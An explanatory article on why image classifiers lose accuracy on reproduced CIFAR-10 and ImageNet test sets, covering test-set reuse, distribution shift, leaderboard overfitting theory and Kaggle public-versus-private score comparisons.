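# Accuracy drops of image classifiers on reproduced test sets and naturally occurring hard images

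## How image classifiers were tested, and the worry about reused test sets

An image classifier is a program that labels a photograph with one of a fixed list of classes, such as "frog", "truck" or "Burmese cat". Researchers judge a classifier by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled images it was not trained on. Through most of the 2010s they relied on a handful of test sets, mainly those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and reported accuracy on both kept rising. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried well-known classifiers on new photographs of the same kinds of object. Accuracy fell by a few percentage points in some cases and almost to zero in others. These results bear on whether years of reusing the same test sets had inflated the scores, and on how fragile classifiers are outside those test sets.

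### Training, validation and test sets

Most image classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, researchers run labelled photographs through it and repeatedly adjust those numbers until its answers match the labels. A large network can learn to classify every training image correctly, so its score on those images is a poor guide to its score on new ones.

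For that reason, researchers divide their images into three sets. They train the network on the training set and use the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment. In a textbook experiment, they use the test set only once, at the end, to measure accuracy.

The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, normally just called "accuracy", which is the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice matches the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among the classifier's five best guesses. The organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition preferred top-5 accuracy because each of their images has only one recorded label, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues explained in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also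 show an apple, and a classifier cannot determine which of the two to name. Competition results usually appear as top-5 error, which is 100% minus top-5 accuracy.

### Building CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers at the University of Toronto made it in 2009 out of a much larger collection, Tiny Images, whose 80 million pictures came from typing about 75,000 nouns into internet search engines. Many of those pictures had little or nothing to do with the search word, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues noted in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). So the Toronto researchers paid students to go through the search results for each class, and for narrower terms under it such as "cargo ship", and throw out the mismatches.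 The instruction sheet asked for photo-realistic images with one prominent object. It allowed odd viewpoints and partly hidden objects as long as the student could still tell what the thing was. The researchers then checked every label, removed near-duplicates and drew 5,000 images per class at random for training, which left 1,000 per class for the test set. (The makers of Tiny Images have since retracted it, because pictures taken from the web in this way can contain sensitive information, as the UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* page notes.)

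ImageNet is far bigger, and by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 full-size images under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Most published results concern the smaller set that the organisers selected for the competition. The 2012 version of this set has 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

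To find candidate images for a class, the ImageNet team searched several image search engines for its synonyms, then widened the search with words from the parent concept and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Almost all of the validation images come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then saw a batch of candidates with a definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the images that contained the object. The team kept an image only if enough workers agreed on it, and the number of votes required depended on the class. An image of a Burmese cat might need five votes, while an image for the general class "cat" might need far fewer. The share of workers who select an image for its class, called its selection frequency, became important in later studies. Russakovsky and colleagues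 checked 1,500 of the competition's test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

The organisers published the labels of the validation images but, after the first year, kept the test labels secret. To get a test score, a team had to upload its classifier's answers to a server, and the rules allowed two uploads a week. The validation set was easier to use because it had no such limit, and most publications report accuracy on it, according to Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, the 2014 paper behind the widely used VGG networks, states that most of its experiments "used the validation set as the test set". Researchers therefore used the same 50,000 photographs to choose between designs and to report how well the chosen design performed.

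### The assumption behind a test score

Researchers use a classifier's test score to estimate its accuracy over all the images it might encounter. They treat those images as draws from a probability distribution D, which is roughly a description of how often each image occurs with each label. If the test images are random draws from D and nobody used them in building the classifier, the score will very probably be close to the true accuracy. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either side of the score.

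Now suppose someone collects a new test set S′, from a distribution D′ that may differ a little from D, and accuracy on it is lower than on the old test set S. Recht and colleagues split the difference into three terms. With A standing for accuracy, their equation becomes:

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The term A(D′) − A(S′) is the random error from sampling the new images, and it is small if the test set is large enough. A large drop in accuracy must then come from the other terms.

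The term A(S) − A(D) is the adaptivity gap. A positive gap indicates adaptive overfitting, in which a test score is too high because people chose or tuned their models using results on that same test set. This can happen without any bad faith. Suppose a student trains 100 versions of a classifier, each of which would classify exactly 90% of all images in D correctly. On a test set of 10,000 images, their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 100 will score about 90.75% on average, which overstates its accuracy by 0.75 points through selection alone. Real versions of one network share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the effect. But a research field that tunes models for ten years runs far more than 100 trials and builds each round on the best models from the last. Theorists have derived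 bounds on how much error such reuse can cause.

The term A(D) − A(D′) is the distribution gap, the effect on accuracy of a distribution shift. A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of images a model is trained on and the kind it is tested on. For example, Recht and colleagues traced the CIFAR-10 images back to their search words and found that the most common one in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", with "stealth fighter" third. A test set full of passenger jets would have the same label and be no harder for people. But a network trained on CIFAR-10 would have had much less training on such planes, so its accuracy could fall even if nobody had tuned it on the old test set. This would be a natural distribution shift, since both sets consist of unmodified photographs; researchers also create artificial shifts by adding noise or blur.

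A single classifier's accuracy drop does not show how much is due to overfitting and how much to distribution shift. Shift is also hard to rule out, because the distribution D has no written definition. CIFAR-10's training and test sets came from a random split of one pool of images. ImageNet's training images, however, came from several search engines and its validation images almost entirely from Flickr, so even the official benchmark does not quite meet the textbook condition that training and test images come from the same distribution.

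### Rising scores and old doubts

The competition results gave people reason for confidence. In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered AlexNet, a deep neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers, and its top-5 error was almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Within two years nearly every entry used the same kind of network. The figures below for 2010 to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and those for later years come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

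| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Top-1 accuracy on the validation set rose as well, from 56.5% for AlexNet to 82.9% for the best network that Recht and colleagues tested.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by a Microsoft team from February 2015, had the subtitle "Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification". Zbigatron's blog post *The Baidu and ImageNet Controversy* gives Microsoft's top-5 error as 4.9%. The human error rate used for comparison, 5.1%, came from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had this annotator practise on 500 images and then label 1,500 test images, choosing up to five of the 1,000 classes for each. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images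 and labelled 258, had a 12.0% error rate. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% were confusions between closely related classes, such as dog breeds, and 24% occurred because the annotator did not know the correct class was an option.

So "better than human" meant a lead of about 0.2 percentage points over one practised person, at a task where knowing dog breeds helps. The same study had already found weaknesses that the overall error rates didn't show. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that appeared very small or thin in the image, and 13% involved photographs with a colour or contrast filter. The human annotator made no errors on small or thin objects and only one on a filtered image.

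Researchers doubted what such scores meant before these claims were made. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros asked whether a model trained on one collection of photographs would work on another. They trained simple classifiers (this was before the deep networks) on each of six collections to find images containing a car. They scored them by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with a car above those without. The classifiers averaged 53.4% when tested on the same collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the other five.

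Some collections are easier than others, which makes it harder to compare a classifier's accuracy across them. A "person" classifier trained on ImageNet, for example, did better on other collections than on ImageNet itself. But Torralba and Efros also trained a program to identify which of twelve collections an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The collections differed in the kinds of images they contained. For cars, Caltech-101 tended towards side views and ImageNet towards racing cars.

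Safety researchers also had reasons to care about unfamiliar inputs. Work on adversarial examples, starting in 2013, had shown that changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image. These changes have to be carefully chosen, and networks handle random ones much better, so the work didn't show how well classifiers would do on ordinary new photographs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, listed robustness to distributional shift as one of five practical research problems.

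A separate worry was adaptive overfitting, which Torralba and Efros called "creeping overfitting". They thought that organisers could largely cure it by changing the images regularly, or by hiding the test set and limiting access to it. ImageNet's organisers did limit access, but in June 2015 they posted a notice saying that a team from the Chinese search company Baidu had got round the limit. The team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, roughly four times what the rules allowed. Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won the ImageNet competition in 2013, said in remarks repeated in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) that anyone who knows the test set can adjust a model's settings to suit it.

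But anyone could do with the validation set what Baidu had done in secret with the test set, and CIFAR-10's test labels were public too. By 2017 CIFAR-10 was the second most common dataset at NIPS, the field's main conference. Recht and colleagues warned in 2018 that researchers might well be producing classifiers that did well on one particular set of test images and failed on new ones. The five best CIFAR-10 classifiers in their study had original accuracies between 96.9% and 97.1%, with a sampling error of about 0.3 points either way for each, so selection by test score could produce differences that small.

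If reusing test sets had inflated accuracy scores, CIFAR-10 seemed more likely to be affected than ImageNet. Its images are tiny and training on them takes little computing power, so far more people had been able to tune models on it, while ImageNet experiments had long been too expensive for many groups. ImageNet also has about 24 times as many training images, each with roughly 100 times as many pixels, and the conventional view was that networks trained on such varied images would generalize better to new photographs.

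## New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 2018 to 2019

To test the two expectations, researchers needed photographs on which nobody had tuned a classifier. Ideally, the makers of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet would have split off a second test set at random from their original images and kept it hidden. Recht and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, knew of no such set, so they repeated the original collection process as closely as they could and ran existing classifiers on the new images. They published the CIFAR-10 results in June 2018 and added ImageNet in 2019.

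### A second CIFAR-10 test set

CIFAR-10 was easier to copy than ImageNet because its source, Tiny Images, still held thousands of unused pictures under the same search words. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the search word behind each one. They listed the 25 most common words for each class, and these 250 words cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10. They left out the rarer words because classifiers had seen few such images in training, and including them might have made the new test set harder by accident. Keeping the same mix of words mattered because pictures for different words in the same class can look quite different. Fire trucks, for example, are mostly red, unlike dump trucks.

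Two of the authors then recreated the original labelling process. The first acted as the student labellers, looking through the existing CIFAR-10 images for each search word and picking similar ones from the unused pictures, following the original instruction sheet. This produced about 9,000 candidates. The second acted as the researchers who had checked the students' work, and removed images that were unclear or broke the instructions. A few search words then had too few images, so the first author looked for more, but only "alley cat" required a search through every available picture.

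The researchers drew a random sample from the remaining images, giving each search word nearly the same share as in CIFAR-10. Stealth bombers, for example, make up 0.94% of the new test set and 0.92% of the original dataset. The researchers then compared each new image with its ten nearest neighbours and removed near-duplicates, since a classifier may label a near-copy of a training image correctly only because it memorised the original.

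They aimed for only about 2,000 images. If a classifier gets 90% of 2,000 images right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, which was precise enough for the differences that interested them, all well above one point. A larger set would have forced them to use more doubtful leftover images. They ran no classifiers on the images until the set was complete, so existing classifiers' mistakes could not influence which images they chose.

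Researchers now call this test set CIFAR-10.1. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning software library, lists two versions. The main results come from version 4, which has 2,021 images and slightly too few ships (8% instead of 10%). Version 6 has exactly 200 images per class. Weaker classifiers score only about 0.3 points higher on version 6, and the best one scores the same on both.

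In 2018 Recht and colleagues tested 30 classifiers on the new CIFAR-10 test set, and all of them scored between 4 and 15 percentage points lower than on the original. Standard VGG and ResNet networks fell from about 93% to about 85%. The best classifier at that time, a Shake-Shake network trained with a technique called Cutout, fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image so that the network cannot rely on any single part of the object. Adding Cutout to this network improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on the original test set, well within the sampling error, but by about 1.5 points on the new one.

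### A second ImageNet validation set

Recht and colleagues next set out to reproduce ImageNet's validation set, to test whether the problem lay with CIFAR-10 itself. If it did, networks trained on ImageNet should do better. They chose the validation set over the official test set because the validation labels are public, and over the training set because the validation images come almost entirely from one source, Flickr. It was also the set that researchers had been tuning on.

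Recht and colleagues searched Flickr for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year immediately after the organisers released the 2012 competition data. They did not use the original period because the ImageNet team might already have taken most of the good images from it, and those left might have included near-copies of ImageNet images that are hard to detect. Moving forward one year risked a change in what people photographed or how, but they judged this the smaller risk.

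The researchers used each class's WordNet synonyms as search terms and downloaded up to 100 Flickr images per class, sorted by upload date. They did not sort by "relevance" or "interestingness" because Flickr may compute those rankings with models trained on ImageNet, which could have favoured photographs that existing classifiers recognise. When a class yielded too few good images, they added words from its parent class, downloaded more results, extended the search by another year and, as a last resort, picked new search terms by hand, including translations. They ended up with 208,145 candidates.

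Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk sorted through the images. As in the original project, each task showed a grid of 48 images for one class. The instructions told workers to select every photograph containing the object, regardless of "occlusions, other objects, and clutter or text in the scene", and to leave out drawings and paintings. At least ten workers judged each image, and the fraction who selected it was its selection frequency.

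Each grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three from the target class and three from a similar class. The researchers resized their new images and disguised the web addresses so that workers could not easily tell old from new. This gave them selection frequencies for old and new images from the same workers, which they needed because the ImageNet team had never published how many votes an image in each class required, and votes from workers hired in 2018 might not be comparable to votes from workers hired between 2010 and 2012.

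Selection frequencies vary a lot from class to class. Images of African elephants usually score between 0.8 and 1.0. Images of nails score much lower because many workers thought "nail" meant a fingernail, when the class is for the metal fastener. Matching only the overall average would have hidden such differences, so the researchers matched each class separately. They sorted the old images of a class into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half the old images were in the top bin, five of the ten new ones would come from that bin. When a bin ran out of candidates, they took images from the next higher one. This makes the test set slightly easier, but it affected only 0.8% of the images.

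Finally, the researchers looked at every chosen image next to a sample of old images from the same class. They removed mislabeled images, drawings, near-duplicates and photographs that were very blurry or showed only a tiny object. Near-duplicates were common in some classes, such as the gymnastics class "horizontal bar", which had many photographs of the same scene at the 2012 Olympics. On one pass, they noticed that about half of their "great white shark" images showed statues or museum models, which were less common in the original set, so they replaced some of these with photographs of live sharks. They did 33 rounds of checking and replacement before they were satisfied.

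Reviewing the images by hand raised a ResNet's accuracy by about four points, which is evidence against the hand-picking having caused the later drop in accuracy. The researchers had saved the list of images after every round of review, and they measured the ResNet's accuracy on each version once the set was complete.

The resulting test set had 10,000 images, ten per class, with an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images. This is the MatchedFrequency version of ImageNetV2, which TensorFlow loads by default and which researchers usually mean when they refer to ImageNetV2.

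### How far accuracy fell

Recht and colleagues tested 34 classifiers on CIFAR-10.1 and 67 on ImageNetV2, using published code for all the neural networks. Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and neural networks lost between 10 and 14 points on ImageNet. The table gives some of these results.

| Dataset | Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
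|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best tested) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet (early network) | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best tested) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
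| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

PNASNet's top-5 accuracy also fell, from 96.2% on the original test set to 90.1% on the new one. PNASNet was one of the best networks of 2018, but its accuracy on the new photographs was between those of the 2013 and 2014 competition winners on the old ones. The paper described this as a loss of about five years of progress.

A drop can come from the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap or random sampling error. Sampling error is the easiest to check. If a classifier gets a share p of n random images right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For ResNet-152 on ImageNetV2, with p = 0.67 and n = 10,000, this is 0.47 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 points either side of the score. Its score on the original validation set has a smaller sampling error because that set has 50,000 images. With both errors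 combined, ResNet-152's drop of 11.3 points is about 22 standard errors. The smallest drop in the study, 2.9 points for the best CIFAR-10 classifier, is about six standard errors.

Chance therefore explains almost none of the drop. The calculation assumes that the new images are random draws from their own distribution D′. If the creators of the new test sets had consistently picked harder images than the original teams did, that difference between D and D′ would count towards the distribution gap.

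### The fitted lines

Although every score fell, the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. None of the 34 on CIFAR-10 moved by more than four places, and none of the 67 on ImageNet moved by more than five in top-1 accuracy. When Recht and colleagues plotted new accuracy against original accuracy, with one point per classifier, the points lay close to a straight line. With accuracies in percent, the lines were:

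CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Wide ResNet, for example, has an original CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.9%. The linear fit gives 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7 = 89.4% on the new test set, where its measured accuracy was 89.7%. ResNet-152 has an original ImageNet accuracy of 78.3%, so the ImageNet fit gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, compared with a measured 67.0%.

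The fitted line relating new accuracy to original accuracy has a slope greater than 1 for both CIFAR-10 (95% confidence interval 1.63 to 1.76) and ImageNet (1.07 to 1.19), so a gain of one point on the original test set typically came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. For example, the Shake-Shake network with Cutout led ResNet-110 by 3.6 points on the original CIFAR-10 test set and by 7.8 points on the new one. If later networks owed their higher scores to tuning on the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The researchers took its growth as evidence against adaptive overfitting.

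Whether better classifiers are less fragile depends on how the loss is measured. The best CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, or 2.8 times as many mistakes. The error rate of cuda-convnet, which lost 11 points, only about doubled, from 11.5% to 22.5%. The pattern is the same on ImageNet, where PNASNet made about 1.6 times as many mistakes on the new images and AlexNet about 1.3 times as many.

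The lines fit some classifiers poorly. For the best CIFAR-10 classifier, the formula gives 93.6%, almost two points below its measured accuracy. The ImageNet formula fails for much weaker classifiers, such as those based on Fisher vectors, the leading approach before neural networks. The best one tested had an original accuracy of 35.1%, for which the formula gives 18.8%, but it scored 24.1% on the new test set. Rescaling the axes produces a line that fits the whole range from 21% to 83%.

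One of the CIFAR-10 networks tested had been trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny, carefully chosen changes. It landed almost exactly on the line, so this training had apparently not helped it with ordinary new photographs. The test covered only one network and one type of adversarial training.

### Three versions of ImageNetV2

Since nobody could recover the original voting thresholds, Recht and colleagues built two more test sets of 10,000 images each from the same Flickr candidates. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten images per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequencies. They checked both sets by hand for wrong labels, as they had done with MatchedFrequency.

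| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) | ResNet-152 top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – | 78.3% |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 67.0% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 75.3% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 80.3% |

The drop almost disappears on Threshold0.7, and on TopImages the classifiers do better than on the original images. Average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest version and the easiest. That is as large as the difference between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and the similarly accurate SqueezeNet networks.

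All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from the same website, and workers selected the images in each set more than 70% of the time on average. A team could have built any of them in good faith as a reproduction of ImageNet. Depending on how it used the workers' votes, it would have reported that classifiers do slightly better or far worse on new images. A statement such as "this network is 78% accurate on ImageNet classes" therefore means little without a description of how people selected the images. Comparisons between networks are safer because the ranking stayed nearly the same on all three sets.

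The researchers could have made the test set even harder. On MatchedFrequency images with selection frequencies between 0.4 and 0.6, average accuracy was about 20 points lower than on the whole set. A test set with more of these images would still have had correct labels, and on average more than half of the workers would still have selected its images. The researchers did not establish what makes such images difficult, but they suggested small objects, colour filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

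Selection frequency clearly affects accuracy, but it does not explain the original drop. Workers selected MatchedFrequency images slightly more often than the old validation images (0.73 against 0.71), which should have made the new set a little easier, but classifiers scored about 12 points lower on it. When old and new images were grouped by selection frequency, accuracy was lower on the new images in every group, by about 20 points in the middle groups and by 5 to 10 points in the lowest and highest. Either the new images differed in some way that the workers' votes did not capture, or the measured frequencies were misleading. Later researchers found that noise in those measurements accounts for a good part of the drop.

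### Checks that failed to explain the drop

The researchers tested several other explanations, mostly on CIFAR-10, where retraining a network is cheap.

One possible explanation for the drop was that the original test set was too easy because it contained near-copies of training images. Recht and colleagues found about 800 of these, 8% of the test set, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of them right. Suppose a network scores 93% overall and gets all of the near-copies right. Its accuracy a on the remaining images then satisfies 0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08, so a is about 92.4%. Removing the near-copies would lower its score by about 0.6 points, while networks at this level lost about 8 points on the new test set. Barz and Denzler, who later replaced the duplicates in CIFAR-10 with new images, counted only 3.25% of the test set as duplicates, which would reduce the effect to about 0.2 points.

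Another possibility was that researchers had chosen training settings that happened to suit the old test images. To check this, a VGG network was retrained with 175 combinations of three settings: the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the strengths of dropout and weight decay, two techniques that discourage memorisation. The best combination raised accuracy on the new test set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Because the settings were compared on the new images, even this small gain may be partly luck.

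The researchers also added a random half of CIFAR-10.1, about 1,000 images, to the training set and tested a VGG network on the other half. In two attempts it scored 85.1% and 85.4%, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. They concluded that either the two distributions were very similar or the network was unable to learn the difference. But the new images made up only 2% of the enlarged training set, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a much larger number would have helped.

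If the old and new test sets differed in some obvious way, a network should be able to learn to tell them apart, as Torralba and Efros's program often could with older collections. Recht and colleagues trained ResNets to identify which CIFAR-10 test set an image came from, using 3,200 images, half from each set. The best accuracy on 800 other images was 53.1%, and the confidence interval included the 50% expected from guessing. The networks could have missed a subtle difference because they had so few training images, but the two sets are evidently much more alike than the collections that Torralba and Efros compared.

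Researchers used cross-validation to test whether the images in the original test sets were special. They split CIFAR-10's training set into five parts and tested three kinds of network on each part in turn, after training on the rest of the data. If years of tuning had fitted networks to the official test images, they should do worse on other images from the same dataset. The VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the five parts, about the same as on the official test set, and 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1.

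For ImageNet, they did the same with five sets of 50,000 training images and a ResNet-50. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on each set, 92.5% on the official validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. This is some evidence against adaptive overfitting, though researchers also tune networks to do well on the training images, so those images may not be entirely "unused".

The researchers also looked through the CIFAR-10.1 images that every classifier got wrong. The labels were correct, and they could recognise the objects. Because they had picked the images themselves, they ran a small experiment with other people, who found the hardest new images no more difficult than the hardest old ones.

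### The authors' conclusion

Recht and colleagues had already blamed a small distribution shift in 2018, and the ImageNet results strengthened their view. In 2019 they concluded that the drops came mainly from the distribution gap, and that classifiers had trouble with images slightly harder than those in the original test sets. They thought the shift probably arose when people chose which images to keep. Labellers may differ in background and pay, the task's layout can affect their choices, and some ImageNet classes, such as "missile" and "projectile, missile", have no clear boundary between them.

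Contrary to expectations, CIFAR-10 classifiers showed no more sign of adaptive overfitting than ImageNet classifiers despite more tuning, and ImageNet's more varied training images had not made its networks noticeably more robust. The best ImageNet network lost 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the best on CIFAR-10.

The researchers argued for a distribution gap partly by eliminating other explanations. They showed that selection rules could shift accuracy by 14 points, but did not identify how the original images differed from their closest reproduction. They recommended that anyone building a new dataset also set aside a "super hold-out", an extra test set from the same collection that stays hidden for several years. Because its images would come from the same distribution as the public test set, any drop beyond sampling error would have to come from adaptive overfitting.

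## Whether reusing the test sets caused the drop

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no such hidden test set, so researchers had to find other ways to estimate how much adaptive overfitting had contributed to the accuracy drops. Theorists had already calculated how much reusing a test set could inflate a score in principle. Other groups studied datasets whose old and new test examples came from the same pool.

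### How much error reuse can cause

Suppose researchers choose k classifiers before seeing any results on a test set of n images. Each score is then an average over n independent images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that one score misses the classifier's true accuracy by more than ε to 2·exp(−2ε²n). The probability that at least one of the k scores misses by that much is at most k times larger, a step known as a union bound. The result, as given by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, is:

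P(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n)). With 10,000 images, ε is 1.4 percentage points for a single classifier, 2.3 points for 1,000 classifiers and 3.0 points for a million. Testing many classifiers therefore makes the accuracy estimates only a little less precise, provided nobody uses the results to decide what to test next.

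In practice researchers do this, and the guarantee then fails. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that the number of test examples needed can then grow in proportion to k rather than to the logarithm of k. The worst-case error therefore grows like √(k/n), which is about 0.32, or 32 percentage points, for 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 images. This figure is only a rough guide because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

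Blum and Hardt described an attack that produces this kind of growth. In a competition with two classes and 10,000 hidden labels, each decided by a coin toss, no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A participant could submit 1,000 random lists of answers, keep the roughly half that score above 50% by luck, and take a majority vote among them for each answer. The kept lists are right about 50.4% of the time on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages, so the combined list scores about 57%. With 10,000 random lists it would score about 71%, but it would still be right only half the time on new examples. If the participant had instead submitted 10,000 lists fixed in advance, the best would very probably have scored less than 52.5%.

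Organisers can defend against this by revealing less. Dwork and colleagues showed that adding a little random noise to each reported score makes the number of examples needed grow only roughly with √k. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, works without noise. The organiser announces a new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a fixed step, say one percentage point, and rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the team sees its old best score again. With a one-point step, a team's score can improve at most about 100 times, and the team learns very little from its other submissions. This limits how many different sequences of experiments the team can run, so a union bound over all of them is enough.

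With a well-chosen step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). Ignoring constants again, this is 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 images, and only 0.13 for a million submissions. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the Ladder, found that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This would have mattered with a team like Baidu's, which had 30 or more accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a vulnerability in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

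Theory could not settle whether reuse caused the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because the typical drops, about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on ImageNet, fall between the values the two formulas give. With 1,000 classifiers, those values are 2.3 and 32 points for CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and 1.0 and 14 points for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

### The argument from diminishing returns

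Recht and colleagues based their case against adaptive overfitting mainly on the slopes of the fitted lines, which were above 1 for both datasets. Heavy overfitting should produce diminishing returns, with slopes below 1. If an early network scores 80% on the old test set and a later one scores 90%, but half of that gain comes from tuning to those particular images, the later network would lead by only five points on new images from the same distribution. A line through many such networks would have a slope of 0.5. In the extreme case, accuracy on new images would stop rising while the old scores kept going up.

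The measured slopes are good evidence against overfitting so severe that years of reported progress were an illusion, but weaker evidence against milder overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reuse might have caused about the same drop in accuracy for every classifier, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. This could happen if, for example, all later networks inherited design choices that early researchers had tuned on the same test images.

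A distribution shift could also hide some overfitting. If the new CIFAR-10 images alone would have produced a slope of 1.8, and overfitting had reduced it to the measured 1.69, the fitted line would still show no sign of overfitting. For ImageNet the slope is close to 1, and after correcting for a bias in how ImageNetV2 was sampled, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) could no longer show that it was above 1. A slope of 1 would still mean that later networks had kept their full lead over earlier ones.

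To remove these doubts, researchers needed a reused test set and an unused one that someone had split at random from the same data.

### Kaggle's public and private scores

The competition website Kaggle has many such pairs. Kaggle usually divides a competition's test examples at random into a public and a private part, and participants submit answers for all of them without knowing which are which. During the competition they see only their public scores, which they can use to improve their next submission. Kaggle reveals the private scores at the end and uses them to pick the winners. Because the split is random, public accuracy minus private accuracy estimates the adaptivity gap without any effect from distribution shift.

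*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Of these, 34 were scored by accuracy, and the table shows the four with the most submissions. The last column gives the approximate gap among the top 10% of submissions, where overfitting should be worst.

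| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Public minus private accuracy, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we predict voting outcomes? | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | near 0 |
| Allstate Purchase Prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | about 1 point |
| TensorFlow Speech Recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | about −1 point |
| Cdiscount's Image Classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | near 0 |

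Results can be far from the worst case, as they were in the speech competition. With 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public examples, √(k/n) is greater than 1, so the worst-case formula allows any score. Yet the best submissions scored slightly higher on the private examples than on the public ones.

In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap was between −2 and +2 points, and the gaps were spread about evenly around zero. Five had larger gaps, with the public scores higher. In one, a contest to recognise the surface under a robot, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random. Another had about 4,000 examples, but all were brain recordings from seven people. Each of the other three had a public or private set of between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues did not count any of the five as adaptive overfitting. They suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable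 minimum to protect against it.

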